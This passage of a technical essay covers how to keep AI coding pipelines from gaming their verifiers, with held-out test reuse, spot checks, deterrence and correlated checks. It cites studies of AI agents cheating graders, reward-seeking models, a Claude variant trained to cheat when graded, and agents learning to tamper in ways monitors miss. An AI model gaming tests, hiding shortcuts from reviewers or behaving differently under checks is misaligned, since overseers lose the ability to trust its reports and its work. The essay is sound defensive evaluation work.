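1 − (1 − 0.02)^20 ≈ 0.33
```

Adding tests brings the risk down again, and the number needed grows slowly.

| Bad programs submitted | Chance of a false pass with 190 tests | Tests that would keep it at about 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 190 |
| 5 | 10% | 270 |
| 20 | 33% | 340 |
| 200 | 98% | 450 |

Each extra test multiplies the chance of a lucky pass by 0.98, so allowing 200 submissions requires less than two and a half times as many tests as allowing one submission. All of this assumes that the pipeline learns nothing about the held-out orders from its failures.

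### What a pipeline can learn from its scores

Suppose the verifier reports how many held-out tests the program passed. A worker changes how the program rounds late fees, the count rises from 150 to 151, and the pipeline keeps the change. The new rounding may be right for one held-out order but wrong for most of the company's other orders. After many such changes, the program fits the 190 held-out orders better than the company's other orders, even though no agent has read any of the held-out ones. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse because each submission depends on earlier scores.

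Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, compare how far scores can drift from the truth with and without this dependence. Let *n* be the number of hidden cases and *k* the number of submissions, and let the error be the gap between a program's score on the hidden cases and its true score on all possible cases. With constants dropped, the largest error grows like this:

```
Submissions fixed in advance:   √(log k / n)
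Adaptive submissions:           √(k / n)
```

With 1,000 hidden cases and 200 submissions, the error in the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.07 for submissions fixed in advance and 0.45 for adaptive ones. These figures show how the error grows and don't forecast its actual size, and the larger one applies to an analyst who tries to inflate the score. Blum and Hardt simulated such an analyst on a contest with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The analyst's final entry had a strongly inflated public score but did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

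An analyst following ordinary practice can also overfit. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 measurements per case, all pure noise. The analyst kept measurements that correlated with the right answer in both the training data and the held-out data, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and scored it on the same held-out data. The reported accuracy was over 63%, though no classifier could truly do better than 50%.

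### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can study the training data freely. For each submission, Thresholdout does the following:

1. Compute the average score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. Add a little random noise to a fixed threshold, such as 0.01.
3. If the two averages differ by less than the noisy threshold, return the training average.
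4. Otherwise, return the held-out average with some noise added, and subtract one from a budget *B*.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

An analyst whose work generalises learns only that the two scores are close. The algorithm gives out a held-out score only when it detects overfitting, and the budget limits how often it does so. With probability 1 − β, each of *m* answers is within τ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided that *n* is at least of the order of

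```
(ln(m/β) / τ²) · min(B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))
```

The number of submissions can therefore grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as few submissions overfit. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. In a second experiment, where 20 of the measurements carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The formula omits large constants. For 20 submissions, one correction, an error of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.1 million held-out orders. In their own experiments, Dwork and colleagues used weaker settings than the proof requires, and they say the proof's values are not meant for direct use. The invoicing company can use the idea, but without the theorem's guarantee. It would also need visible and held-out tests that are comparable. Most of its visible tests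 use one feature and most of its held-out tests combine several, so Thresholdout would keep detecting a gap that comes partly from difficulty.

A second algorithm in the same paper, SparseValidate, suits a pass/fail check better. It answers yes-or-no questions about the held-out data and limits both the number of questions and the number of "yes" answers. Its guarantee comes from counting the sequences of answers an analyst could have seen. If only a few are possible, the analyst can't have learned much about the data.

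This argument is reassuring for the invoicing loop if the verifier returns only pass or fail and the loop stops at the first pass. A pipeline making its tenth submission has then seen nine failures, whatever the hidden orders contain. Because only one history is possible, the submissions might as well have been fixed in advance, and the table above still gives a reasonable estimate of the risk.

Hints quickly raise the bound on the risk of a false pass. Suppose that after each failure a person tells the pipeline either "single features fail" or "combinations fail". The number of possible histories doubles with every failure. Over three submissions there are seven cases (1 + 2 + 4), and with a 2% chance of a lucky pass in each, the risk of a false pass could be as high as 14%. Over 20 submissions there are more than a million cases, and the bound becomes useless. Honest workers would probably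 stay far below these ceilings, but the company should count each hint as a use of the test set. The advice suggested earlier, to redesign a calculation after someone has read the pattern of failures, also counts as a hint.

### The Ladder

Sometimes a pipeline needs to know whether it is making progress. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this purpose, with machine-learning contests in mind:

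1. Score the submission on the hidden cases.
2. If it beats the best score so far by more than a set margin, round the new score to a multiple of that margin, publish it and record it as the best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

The Ladder never reveals small random differences between submissions, so a contestant can't exploit them. The best score can rise only a limited number of times before it reaches the maximum, so there are few possible histories of feedback, however many entries the contestant makes. With a suitable margin, the error in the best score grows like (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), which is about 0.17 for *k* = 200 submissions and *n* = 1,000 cases. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can beat a rate of √(log *k* / *n*), or about 0.07 in this example.

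The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far. Earlier work showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately score many more than *n*² adaptive submissions. The Ladder avoids that limit by not giving most submissions their own score.

Choosing the margin in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new submission with the best one case by case, and requires an improvement larger than one standard error of the difference. Suppose a new version of the invoicing program fixes 10 of the 190 held-out orders and breaks 4. The gain is 3.2 percentage points and the standard error is 2.0, so the verifier reports the gain. If the new version fixes 5 and breaks 3, the gain is 1.1 points and the standard error is 1.5, so the verifier gives the pipeline only the old score.

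This version stayed accurate in the simulated attack and did little harm to honest contestants. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real entries in a photo-quality contest, the rankings were almost the same as the official ones.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tried an even stricter version on AI agents. Their agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, developed machine-learning models and learned only whether each one beat the previous best. On all eight datasets, the final models were at least as good on fresh data as those of agents that saw full scores. The same counting argument gives a margin of error for the *j*-th improvement among *T* submissions:

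```
√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ),   where N = C(T − 1, j − 1)
```

Here *N* is the number of possible histories and δ is the accepted chance of error for that improvement. With 5,000 cases, 50 submissions and up to seven improvements, the margin rises from 2.4 points for the first improvement to 4.7 for the seventh. For the invoicing company, with 190 tests, 20 submissions and up to three improvements, the margin at the third would be 16 points. The company could use a set that small to detect a large improvement, but not to certify that the program is good enough to send out bills.

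The company also has to count submissions across the whole pipeline. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses contestants with several accounts under the Ladder, and its bound on the number of test cases grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five workers with separate scoreboards and a shared memory are like one contestant with five accounts.

### Why Kaggle contestants overfitted so little

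The worst case seems to be rare among people. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 contests on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle scores entries on one part of the test set during a contest, then picks the winners using another part, on which contestants have had no feedback. A gap between the two scores suggests overfitting.

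Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. Even among the top entries, the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. One speech-recognition contest drew 24,263 submissions on only 3,171 public cases. That makes √(*k*/*n*) greater than 1, so the worst case would allow any error. Yet the public and final scores of its top entries differed by only about a point, and the final scores were higher. Many teams shared those submissions, so no single contestant got nearly that much feedback. Roelofs and colleagues doubt that limiting reuse makes much difference, and think that differences between the test data and real use may be a bigger problem.

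Blum and Hardt offer the plausible explanation that contestants who use the public score only to check whether a new entry is well above their previous best are, in effect, running the Ladder on themselves. Automated search often avoids this kind of overfitting too. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analysed runs in which software tunes a model's settings against a validation score, and found no such overfitting in about 60% of them.

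In *cua-speedrun* (2026), by contrast, a coding agent had to choose 32 of 107 computer-use tasks so that a model's results on those 32 would predict its score on all 107. The agent had results from six models and received only the average prediction error after each attempt. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00, so the search had not improved the method.

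The number of cases probably explains much of this contrast. The feedback in *cua-speedrun* came from six models, whereas Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples on most of their tasks. In the Kaggle study, the accuracy contests with unusually large gaps had either very small test sets or two parts that were not comparable. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum, far more than the invoicing company's 190.

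Incentives also differ. A Kaggle contestant who overfits the public score loses the prize, because the final score decides the winner. The invoicing loop ends as soon as the program passes, so a replanning agent has no comparable reason to avoid overfitting unless the company adds its own final test.

The risk of overfitting also depends on the kind of solution. Bertran and colleagues found that a fresh agent could usually match a good machine-learning model from a description of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because the model consisted of a few familiar choices. An invoicing program can hold hundreds of special cases, which leaves far more room to fit individual orders. When the researchers gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents overfitted by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Fresh agents working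 from short descriptions failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, and also failed on 6 of the other 64.

The company could use this as an occasional test. It would ask for a short description of how the new program calculates tax, give that description and the request to a fresh agent, and check whether the program it writes performs about as well. A table of memorised invoices would not fit in the description. But a complicated, legitimate tax rule might not fit either, so a failure would be a reason to read the code but would not prove that the program had memorised invoices.

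### Replacing the tests

Limiting feedback keeps a test set useful for longer, but evaluators still need new tests when the old ones become known. One source is newly published problems. LiveCodeBench, the collection of contest problems that *ImpossibleBench* drew on, records when each problem was published, so evaluators can choose problems published after a model was trained. LiveBench, another public benchmark, adds new questions over time.

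The invoicing company can draw new test cases from its old program, which keeps billing customers until the new one takes over, so every working day produces new orders with new invoices. If the company freezes a submission on Monday and tests it on Tuesday's orders, no agent can have seen the answers while it was writing that version.

Another approach is to generate inputs at grading time. Zeng and colleagues do this in *Multi-step SWE* for tasks in which agents have to speed up existing code. An early verifier repeated its inputs, so a submission that stored earlier outputs made one encryption function appear to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call and checks correctness and speed on different inputs, so storing outputs no longer helps.

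For the invoicing program, a generator could vary the quantities, dates, currencies and delivery addresses in an order, and the old program, running on the grading machine, would produce the expected invoice. The company should log the random seed, the number that determines the generator's choices, so that it can recreate any disputed test. It should also have a person check some of the expected invoices, since a tax error in the old program can recur in hundreds of them.

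Public test suites are harder to hide because models may have seen them in training. For tasks that follow a public standard, Zeng and colleagues therefore add altered versions of the official tests. In one task, agents build software that processes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, and some of the official test cases reappear with different account balances and computation limits. An agent that relies on memorized answers fails these altered cases. But because the scores require passing both kinds of test, they don't show how much the alterations reduced gaming.

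The company could measure this for its own program by changing only the amounts in its 250 visible orders. A program that passes all 250 originals and 245 of the altered copies is probably calculating, while one that passes all the originals but only 120 of the copies has probably memorised invoices. Because the originals and copies are about equally difficult, a gap between their results is better evidence of memorisation than the gap between single-feature and combined tests in SpecBench.

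### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after experienced engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026) ("Why SWE-bench Verified can no longer measure frontier coding ability") explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the remaining problems were the cause of the slow progress.

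Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share, such as a function name the problem never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

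OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the answers in training. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original human repair for some problems. Separately, one problem's tests required an option that its description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed it recalling that option from the software's later release notes.

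The two defects made each other worse. The 59.4% is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If none of those could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that models had reached. Near that ceiling, remembering the original repair gives a model an advantage that better programming can't, so further gains increasingly reflect memory. In the first section's terms, *h* had become very small on the remaining problems.

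The problems had been public, so hiding the verdicts would not have saved the benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in the meantime because it had found less contamination there. But Jain's results at Cursor showed that agents with web access could look up many of those repairs too. OpenAI says it is investing in private tests that experts write from scratch. The invoicing company should likewise keep its held-out orders out of any data that a model supplier may use for training, including transcripts of grading runs.

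### A schedule for the invoicing program

The company can prepare several held-out sets of 190 orders, with the same number of orders for each feature and combination. If checking an expected invoice against the written rules takes five minutes, each set costs about 16 hours of someone's time. As before, a held-out set runs only when the program passes every visible test, and the pipeline learns only whether it passed. The company would then follow three rules:

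1. Retire each set after five failed submissions, or as soon as anyone passes on a hint from it.
2. Add the retired set to the visible tests and bring in a new one.
3. When a program passes, freeze it and run it once on a final set that the company has never used.

Five is a compromise, not a figure from theory. It gives the pipeline several chances without using up the sets too quickly. After five failures, the workers probably need to see some of the orders they are getting wrong. With 20 rounds, the company would use at most four working sets, and often fewer, since many rounds will fail the visible tests.

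The final set does most to prevent lucky passes. A program that gets 2% of invoices wrong has about a 2% chance of passing it, however it got through the earlier tests. If 20 such programs have a 33% chance of producing a false pass on the working sets, the final set cuts that chance to about 0.7%. A program that fails the final set goes back to the loop, and the company needs another unused set before it can try again, which it can draw from the new orders that arrive each day.

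Using new tests in every round would let the pipeline resubmit the same faulty program until it drew a set that the program passed, whereas on a fixed set an unchanged program would fail again. The verifier should therefore refuse any program it has already rejected. Adding retired sets to the visible tests means that later versions must also handle the orders that earlier versions mishandled. A worker could still make a trivial change to get another draw, which is another reason to limit the total number of submissions.

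The company should retire a test set early if an expected total from it turns up in a worker's files, or if the company changes a tax rule and some of the expected invoices become wrong. It should also review any test that every version fails, because the test itself may be wrong.

New test sets make scores harder to compare. Bertran and colleagues recount that when researchers built new test sets for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, accuracy fell noticeably, but most of the improvements that models had made on the old sets carried over. The new images were probably somewhat harder, so a company that looked only at the drop in accuracy could have mistaken it for overfitting.

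The invoicing company can avoid this mistake by keeping frozen copies of earlier versions, running them on each new set, and comparing versions only on the same orders. A copy from before the first held-out run is especially useful. If that copy passes 80% of both the old and new sets, while the latest version falls from 95% to 85%, the latest version has probably been fitted to the old set. With 190 orders in each set, chance alone can lower the latest version's score by about six points, so the company shouldn't read much into smaller differences.

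## Checking a random sample in depth

The company can use the final set of unused orders to test whether the new program prints the right totals, but not how it calculates them. A late fee that is right for all 190 may come from a formula that fits only the amounts in the tests. Someone could check for this by reading the code and working through the billing rule by hand, but that takes much longer than running a test. The company doesn't have time to do this for the whole program, so it does a spot check on a randomly drawn part.

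Suppose the program consists of 600 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job, such as calculating a late fee). If examining one function takes an hour, examining the whole program would take 600 hours, and a 5% sample would take 30.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the finished program and store a copy where the pipeline cannot write.
2. Only then draw the sample, using randomness that the pipeline cannot read.
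3. Examine each function in the sample by the costlier method.
4. Carry out the response that the company wrote down before the draw.

The company draws the sample only after the program is frozen, for the same reason that the verifier generates fresh test inputs at grading time. An agent that knew which 30 functions the company would read could write those properly and take shortcuts in the other 570. A rule such as "every twentieth function", or a random seed stored with the project, would let the agent work out the sample in advance. The company could instead use dice or a random number that the grading machine produces after the freeze. The draw also has to be final. If a manager can draw again after an awkward result, or the pipeline can withdraw its program once it sees the list, the sample is no longer random.

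The examination must be able to find faults that the tests miss, so rerunning the tests on the sampled functions would add nothing. A programmer could check each function against the written billing rules, trace where every number in it comes from, and compare its results with hand calculations for a few orders.

The company should decide its response in advance, because the easy reaction to a bad function is to repair it and move on. If 30 of the 600 functions contain shortcuts, a 5% sample will include 1.5 of them on average, so this reaction leaves about 28 in place. One confirmed shortcut should instead fail the whole submission, and the company should then read everything the same worker agent wrote. A second person should first confirm that the problem is a shortcut, because an accidental bug calls for a milder response.

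### What a sample catches

Let *q* be the share of items that the company examines, and *d* the chance that an examination recognises gaming when it is there. The chance of finding at least one of *k* gamed items is then

```
1 − (1 − qd)^k
```

With 5% of functions in the sample, 30 gamed functions and an examination that never misses, this comes to 79%. If the examination misses half of what it looks at, the chance falls to 53%, and the company has to examine 10% of the functions to get back to 79%. (The formula treats each function's selection as independent. For a fixed sample of 30 out of 600, the answer is almost the same.)

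| Gamed functions | 5% examined | 10% examined | 20% examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 30 | 79% | 96% | 99.9% |

A *d* of about one half is reasonable if a language model does the reading, because the judges that Zhong and colleagues tested in *ImpossibleBench* caught 42% to 65% of the cheating on software tasks.

The top row shows the weakness of sampling. A 5% sample would miss a single shortcut 95% of the time, even if it were in the function that converts currencies and could spoil every foreign bill. The company should therefore always examine the few functions that could do the most damage, and sample from the rest. It should also be cautious about a clean result. Even if the examination is perfect and finds all 30 sampled functions clean, up to about 55 of the 600 could still be gamed, at the usual 95% confidence level.

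### When the prospect of a check deters

A spot check can also influence work before anyone does it, if the planner expects the check and has something to lose. Let *g* be what the planner gains by gaming an item instead of doing it honestly. If the company catches it, the planner forfeits *g* and loses a further *L*. Its expected gain from gaming is

```
(1 − qd)·g − qd·L
```

which is zero or less when

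```
q ≥ g / (d(g + L))
```

With *g* = 1, *L* = 9 and *d* = 0.5, the company has to check 20% of the functions. Reading them takes 120 hours, twice the time needed for a 79% chance of finding at least one of 30 gamed functions with the same examination.

The penalty matters as much as the rate. If the company merely sends a gamed function back to be redone, *L* is zero and the required rate is 1/*d*, or 200%, so no amount of checking would deter gaming. Failing the whole submission raises *L*, because the pipeline then loses its honest work as well. A better examination also lowers the required rate, which drops to 10% if *d* rises from 0.5 to 1.

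This reasoning assumes that the planner has information about penalties and acts to avoid them. A planner that has no memory of penalties and was not trained on them will not be deterred, regardless of the formula's result. Even if the company caught shortcuts in 20 consecutive jobs, the pipeline would start the next job the same way.

The company can state the checking rate and the penalty in the request, but a warning can't reliably replace experience. When Kouremetis threatened agents with automatic failure, eight of the 22 models still got passes by cheating. Telling the orchestrator why its last submission failed gives it some memory within the job. It also reveals which shortcut the reviewer can recognise, so the next plan may be honest or may just use a shortcut that is harder to spot.

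An outside firm that supplies the agents, or an engineer who chooses the prompts and the model, may respond to spot checks even when the agents don't, because people remember penalties. The field evidence on deterrence is about people and firms like these.

### Evidence from road projects and factories

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a road with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the money was allocated but before building began, officials in randomly chosen areas learned that auditors would certainly come.

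To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug ten holes at random places in each finished road, estimated what the materials and labour had cost, and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. The villagers didn't learn of this spot check until the surveyors arrived, after the road was finished.

A guaranteed audit reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%. The estimated effect ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points depending on the method and on which works the comparison included, and Olken settled on about eight. Villages that auditors had visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their audit, which suggests that the reduction came from the threat of an audit rather than from any correction by the auditors.

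A 100% audit rate left so much spending missing because, in the formula's terms, *d* and *L* were both low. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but it was nearly always procedural, such as a missing receipt, and did not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, and the main sanction was having the findings read out at a village meeting. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, and so had more to lose, estimated missing spending under the audit was only about 6%. This is consistent with the formula, but it is a result for one subgroup and deserves some caution.

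Some officials may also have switched to a benefit that the auditors did not examine. In villages facing an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, against an average of 30% for all households. Olken interprets this as a substitute for theft but acknowledges that officials may have trusted relatives to work well. If the company's reviewers read only tax calculations, they would similarly miss shortcuts in the discount rules.

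The road audits were announced and certain, so the experiment measures the effect of the checking rate, not the effect of surprise. Olken thought that a rate of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit at a lower cost, but he did not test either rate.

The checks relied more on surprise in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own environmental auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent team repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone could know the rate, but the team came unannounced. In the second year, auditors whose readings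 agreed with the team's earned more.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, while 59% of the independent readings were over it. Across all pollutants, the new arrangement made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. The plants also responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop at the dirtiest ones.

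Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution under the new terms, so better auditors can't explain the change. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the four reforms as a package and can't tell how much the random repeat readings contributed. The plants also knew the dates of the original audits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters harder on those days.

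The invoicing company can copy this design for its reviewers. If a contractor or another language model reads the 30 functions, the company could then pick six at random for a second reviewer to read again, and make the contractor's fee depend on the result.

### When to announce what the company will check

In both experiments, the people involved could know the rate. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, argued that it is sometimes better to publish the targets as well, even though this seems to help anyone who wants to game the check.

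Lazear uses speeding as a metaphor. If police can watch only a few stretches of a long road and keep the locations secret, drivers face a small chance of a fine everywhere. When that chance is too small to slow anyone down, announcing the locations works better because drivers at least slow down there. Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. He recommends announcing exactly what the test will require for students who find learning difficult. A vaguer standard works better for more able students, since a modest chance that a topic will come up is enough to make them study it.

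The deterrence formula gives the same pattern. Suppose the company can carry out 30 examinations. With *g* = 1 it needs a rate of 20%, but spreading 30 examinations over 600 functions gives only 5%, which is too low to deter shortcuts. If it announces that all 30 will come from the 150 functions that handle tax and currency, the rate there rises to 20%. That is enough to deter shortcuts in those functions, but the company has to rely on its ordinary tests for the other 450. If honest work is easy, however, the gain from gaming may be only 0.2. The required rate is then about 4.3%, so a secret draw from all 600 functions is enough to deter shortcuts in all of them.

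A company can also concentrate its checks in time. In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) showed that when police want to minimise crime, occasional intense surveillance at random times can be part of the best strategy. For the invoicing company, this could mean examining 20% of the functions in one in four submissions, and telling the pipeline before it starts each of those submissions.

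These arguments depend on deterrence, so they barely apply to a planner that doesn't weigh the risk. Announcing the targets to such a planner only lets it know in advance which functions will be checked. A clean sample from the 150 announced functions would also be no evidence about the other 450. A company that mainly wants to catch bad work, or to estimate how much of it there is, should keep its choice of functions secret until after the freeze.

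### Training on the results of spot checks

If a developer also uses spot-check results to train the model, the average reward for gaming an item, relative to honest work, is again (1 − *qd*)*g* − *qdL*. While this is positive, training tends to reinforce gaming, even if the model never reasons about penalties. The developer can in principle make up for a low checking rate with a large *L*, since the penalty is just a number in the training program, but rare and very large penalties tend to make learning unstable.

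A more serious problem is that *d* differs from one shortcut to another. When it is zero, no sampling rate or penalty helps, and training may push the model towards those shortcuts. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* gives the example of an agent that learned to tamper undetected once its trainers penalised the tampering they could detect.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) set up the same problem for a small language model in six toy environments, each with a monitor that could detect only some versions of a hack. Penalties based on the monitor's findings failed to suppress the versions it could not detect. The researchers had tuned the environments to produce this failure, so the result shows that the problem can arise but not how common it is. They also tested a monitor with blind spots rather than a random check.

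The company probably won't train its own model, but its supplier may want to train on the spot-check results. If the company agrees, it should reserve one method of examination and never share its findings. Otherwise the company could not tell a model that has stopped taking shortcuts from one that has learned which shortcuts the reviewers miss.

### Signs that reveal a check

A sample drawn after the freeze cannot affect how the pipeline wrote a function. The finished program can still behave differently during a test, and a pipeline whose work is ongoing, like the one that answers support tickets, may recognise a test case.

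Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that did this. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that the cars' software detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

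More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the software recognised them. Even a checking rate of 100% catches almost nothing when *d* is close to zero. A week after its first formal notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for such software. It also stopped relying exclusively on laboratory tests, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015).

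A language model may do the reverse and behave worse when it sees a check. In an August 2026 study of how flawed training tasks affect a model, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. This model cheated readily on graded tasks. On tasks that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, and resisted attempts to persuade it to escape its environment. But the researchers could get it to do these things by telling it in the prompt that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

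This model was deliberately made extreme, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how often a commercial model would react this way. There is some evidence for the mechanism, though. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it adapts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards, and reports that several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward at some points in training.

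*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared models trained to game their tasks with the same models before that training. On four coding-style evaluations, the trained models generally leaned further towards what they believed the grader favoured when this conflicted with what another authority, such as the user, wanted. The documents that gave the models these beliefs never mentioned the exploits the models had been trained on. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a general tendency to satisfy graders and not just a few tricks.

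Ordinary users may see less of this behaviour. Astral Codex Ten also discusses the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable for everyday work and has seen none of the elaborate cheating that evaluators report. He suspects that such cheating mostly happens in graded tasks. This is one person's experience, and it gives the invoicing company little reassurance, because a loop that returns a list of failed tests up to 20 times closely resembles a graded task.

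A visible check can therefore mislead in either direction. If the company sampled a product like Volkswagen's, it would underestimate the faults in the rest. With a model like Anthropic's, it would overestimate them because the check itself would cause some of the gaming. Checked and unchecked work should look alike so that the sample represents the rest.

The simplest way to do this is to examine real work after it is finished. Suppose the new program prints 4,000 invoices a month. At the end of the month, the company draws 200 of them at random and an accountant recalculates each one. Nothing can mark those 200 orders while the program is handling them, because nobody has chosen them yet. If the program gets 2% of invoices wrong, the sample has about a 98% chance of including at least one error. The company can sample closed tickets from the support pipeline in the same way, which is safer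 than sending in invented customers.

Before the program goes live, the company can only use test orders. It should send them through the same channel as real orders, at similar times of day and with equally untidy details. To check whether the test orders are still recognizable, it can mix 100 of them with 100 real ones and ask a language model to sort them. Guessing would get about half right, give or take seven percentage points, so a clearly better score means that the test orders still differ from real ones in some detectable way. A score near half is less conclusive, since a different model might detect differences that this one missed.

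None of these AI experiments varied the rate of random checks, so they don't show how much a 5% or 20% rate would deter an agent. The company can estimate this for its own pipeline by mentioning the spot check in the requests for only a random half of its jobs, then examining both halves equally closely. If shortcuts are just as common in both, mentioning the check deters little, and the company should choose its sample size based on what it needs to catch bad work.

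## Requiring several independent checks to agree

An accountant who recalculates invoices from the billing rules may catch an old tax error that every test missed. The company could also combine different kinds of check, accepting a program only if it passes the held-out tests, a reading of its code and an inspection of what the workers did. Combining checks adds less protection if they make their mistakes on the same programs.

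### What independence buys, and what it costs

Suppose two checks each pass 10% of bad programs. If their errors are independent, both pass the same bad program only 1% of the time. If the errors correlate, the joint rate is

```
p² + ρ·p(1 − p)
```

where *p* is the share of bad programs that each check passes and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With ρ = 0.5 the joint rate is 5.5%, so the second check removes less than half of the false passes instead of nine-tenths of them. A bad program that gets past one check then has a 55% chance of getting past the other. (If the checks have different rates *p* and *q*, the joint rate is *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).)

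A correlation near 0.5 requires only that half of the bad programs each check passes have a fault that neither check can detect. The foreign-currency rounding error was such a fault, because a second set of tests from the same archive would also have contained no foreign orders. More checks of the same kind barely help. If 5% of bad programs have such a fault, a third check lowers the share that pass every check only from 5.3% to 5.0%, and further checks cannot bring it below 5%.

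Every added check also rejects some good work. If three checks each reject 5% of good programs, independently of one another, together they reject about 14% (1 − 0.95³). The table shows both effects for a pipeline that submits nine bad programs for every good one.

| Checks that must all pass | Bad programs passed | Good programs rejected | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 5% | 49% |
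| Two, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 7% | 35% |
| Two, independent | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Three, independent | 0.1% | 14% | 1% |

More false rejections may be acceptable when a false pass would produce wrong bills. In a loop, though, a false rejection wastes a round and also leads the workers to change a program that was already right.

### Different evidence, authors and files

Checks are more likely to fail on different programs if they use different evidence. Tests examine behaviour, while reading the code can reveal stored invoices in a program that passes every test. A record of the process can show that a worker opened the billing database, even if the finished code contains no sign of it. As the BenchShield comparison suggested, that record should come from the infrastructure, not from the agent's own transcript.

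*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, shows what tests alone can miss. When one of the team's models did coding tasks, 60% of all runs passed the tests, compared with 72% of the runs in which the agent had retrieved an existing solution. These runs were therefore more likely to pass than the others, and only the process record could identify them.

A check and the solution it scores should also have different authors. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) applies this separation in a system that generates practice tasks for agents that operate desktop and web software. One agent, the Generator, writes scripts that create a task's starting state and a correctly finished state. Another, the Discriminator, writes the program that scores attempts. When a single agent did both jobs, the scoring program tended to repeat the construction steps instead of checking whether the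 task was complete.

The Discriminator runs in a separate process and cannot open the Generator's scripts or working folder. It gets the task description and can inspect the two resulting states through a restricted interface. An orchestrator accepts the task only if:

- both of the Generator's scripts run without error;
- the finished state scores 1 and the starting state scores 0;
- the scoring program contains none of a list of forbidden shortcuts, such as giving marks merely because a file exists.

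If these conditions fail after five rounds, the system discards the task. Accepted tasks then go to a panel of models from different developers, which rejected about 3,100. Finally, a strong agent attempts each remaining task, a stage that removed another 1,278 and left 32,112. So about 12% of the tasks that the first two agents had accepted failed a different kind of check later.

Wang and colleagues offer only indirect evidence that the barrier itself reduces gaming, and they acknowledge that some gaming may remain. The evidence is that models trained on the tasks improved steadily, without the instability that exploitable scoring often causes. Both agents also read the same guide to each application, so a mistake in the guide could end up in both the solution and the check.

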